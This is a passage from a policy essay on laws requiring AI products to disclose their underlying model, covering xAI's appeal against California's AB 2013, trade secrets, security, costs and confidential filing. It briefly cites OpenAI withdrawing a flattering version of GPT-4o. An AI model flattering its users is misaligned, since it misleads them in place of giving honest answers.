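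xAI has appealed. Its opening brief in May called the ruling "flawed from top to bottom", according to Moreno (2026), in *X.AI Urges 9th Circ. To Block Calif. AI Data Disclosure Law*. California replied in July that the law covers "classic commercial speech", as MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026) reports. The Knight Institute, a free-speech organisation at Columbia University, might have been expected to take xAI's side. Instead, Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) supports a relaxed test for laws that give people accurate information about products. The appeals court had published no decision by November 28, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*

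### From training data to a model's name

A product maker could avoid xAI's main mistake by stating exactly what the supposed secret is, such as "Pencilcase runs on Heron 4." A court would then have to consider whether the secret was valuable and whether the maker had protected it. The maker would probably lose if it used a popular model in an ordinary way. It would have a better case if it could show that rivals had tried and failed to identify the model.

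Requiring a company to disclose a model's name is easier to defend on free-speech grounds than requiring it to disclose training data, because the name is short, factual and about the product on sale. The company's best reply would be that a public label goes further than necessary when a regulator could collect the name in confidence. A state would then have to explain why the public needs the name, and could cite the Kumma bear, whose advertised model led PIRG to OpenAI.

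A duty to publish the whole system prompt would be harder to defend because some prompts contain opinions, such as Grok's instructions about media bias and "politically incorrect" claims. In 2024, the same appeals court applied strict scrutiny to a California law that made social media companies report their content moderation policies. A rule limited to facts, such as whether a filter is on, would carry less legal risk.

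xAI's complaint about vagueness is a useful warning for anyone drafting a declaration law. The law would have to settle whether "model" includes a filter model, and what a product should declare if it uses a router.

AB 2013 might even lead to some model declarations. Bernal did not decide whether it covers systems a company licenses from someone else, because xAI had not said it used any. The law's definition of a developer includes anyone who "designs, codes, produces, or substantially modifies" an AI system or service, which could describe Pencilcase's maker. But the maker doesn't know what data Heron used. If courts decided that the maker still had to publish a summary, the obvious solution would be to name Heron 4 and link to Heron's summary.

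### Would disclosure help attackers?

An attacker who knows that Pencilcase uses Heron 4 can concentrate on weaknesses already found in that model. A public register could make this worse by letting the attacker find every product that shares a weakness. A school district would want to run the same search, so a register can't help the district without also helping an attacker.

The district gains more from disclosure than an attacker does. An attacker can try the same attack on many products without knowing what is inside them, and loses little by guessing wrong. If the district guesses wrong, it may leave children using a faulty app or switch off a safe one. The argument that attackers can find out anyway is reasonable for a popular model's name, but weaker for an exact version and weaker still for filter thresholds.

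One compromise is to give the public a less specific version label. Parents would see "Heron 4", while customers and regulators would see "heron-4-2026-09-10". The district could still find the faulty September release. But an independent researcher who got a fasting plan from Pencilcase would not know which release produced it, and might fail to reproduce it with a different one.

The maker could instead publish exact versions after a delay of, say, 30 days. This would help people investigate an old conversation, but many warnings would come too late. OpenAI withdrew the flattering version of GPT-4o within a week, so the public would have learned of the change almost a month after it happened. It would be better to end the delay as soon as the supplier has fixed a known flaw, with a maximum period so that a slow supplier can't put off disclosure indefinitely. Some downloaded copies would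 still have the flaw when the details came out.

### What it would cost a small company

Writing Pencilcase's declaration took an afternoon. Updating it every week, at 15 minutes each time, would take another 13 hours a year, or $780 at $60 an hour. Pencilcase has 40,000 students, who would bring in $2.4 million a year at $5 a month each, so the updates would cost about 0.03 per cent of revenue. For a two-person company with 500 subscribers at the same price, they would cost 2.6 per cent.

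Storing the records should be cheap. If each student received 250 replies a year, Pencilcase would log 10 million of them. At 200 bytes each for the time, model, version and filter results, the log would take up 2 gigabytes, which fits on a memory stick. Legal advice could easily cost more than storage, especially if every state had its own form.

Old products are the most expensive to document. xAI complained that AB 2013 could force it to find records for every model it had released since 2022. A declaration law could avoid this by covering only products still on sale. It could also exempt small companies, but a small company can sell a dangerous toy. A better compromise would be to require every company to give the model's name and version, and to require detailed logs only for products that are popular or meant for children. Investigators would then have less evidence when a less popular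 product for adults caused harm.

### Contracts, blame and prejudice

A supplier's contract may forbid a product maker to use the supplier's name. The maker could not then join a voluntary declaration scheme without breaching the contract. A legal duty to disclose would usually solve the problem, because confidentiality clauses commonly allow disclosures that the law requires. The law could state explicitly that such contracts do not prevent disclosure, and let makers give the name in plain text, without a logo that might suggest an endorsement.

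Disclosure is harder to require when a supplier lets a partner try a new model before announcing it, because naming the model would reveal the supplier's plans. The partner could use a code name for a few months if it gave the real name to a regulator. Users would then be trying an unannounced model without knowing which one, so this exception would not suit a children's app.

Naming a model can also lead people to blame the wrong company. If Pencilcase turned off its output filter and a student received a fasting plan, the headlines might still be about Heron. Keeping the model's name secret doesn't prevent this, since reporters can guess it or repeat an old advertisement. The fairest remedy is to publish the filter's status beside the model's name and let the supplier reply, but the maker then has to reveal more about its product to protect its supplier's reputation. Heron might also decide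 that children's apps weren't worth the bad publicity and refuse to serve any of them, including those from careful makers.

Some customers will reject a model because of the country it comes from, and a manufacturer that expects this may pay more for a worse model. Also declaring where the model runs could reduce misunderstandings. Leaving the country off the label would achieve little, because anyone can look up who made Qwen. Only hiding the model's name would prevent the prejudice, but that would also withhold the name from buyers who have a legal or security reason to ask for it.

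### Filing in confidence

A regulator could collect most of this information without publishing it. Pencilcase would report which model it uses, along with its version history, full system prompt and filter rules. Rivals would learn nothing, customers would have no new reason to reject a model because of its origin, and officials could still find every product that used a faulty release. Hattingh accepts that disclosure to regulators could plausibly serve some of the public interest behind AB 2013. The FDA is considering a similar arrangement for model suppliers.

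As with the FDA's idea, outsiders would have to trust officials to use the files. A central store of system prompts would also be a tempting target for thieves.

Companies can also overuse trade secret claims. Oregon lets drug companies mark parts of their price reports as trade secrets. By May 2020 they had made 4,865 such claims in 1,112 reports, more than four per report. The total had passed 10,500 by December 2023, according to figures that Koh and Bea cite, and the state had not published any of the information. Some of the claims may well be valid, and the lawsuit may have made officials cautious. Still, if Pencilcase could keep an item confidential by ticking a box, it would have little reason not to. A declaration law could require a short justification and a public entry marked "withheld" for each claim, and it could bar such claims for the model's name.

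The law would also have to specify from the start which items could become public, and when. Suppose a state promised permanent secrecy and then, after a child was hurt, decided to publish Pencilcase's system prompt. The company could argue that it was in the same position as Monsanto between 1972 and 1978. That argument would be much weaker if the law had provided from the start that prompts would become public after two years, or sooner after a serious incident.
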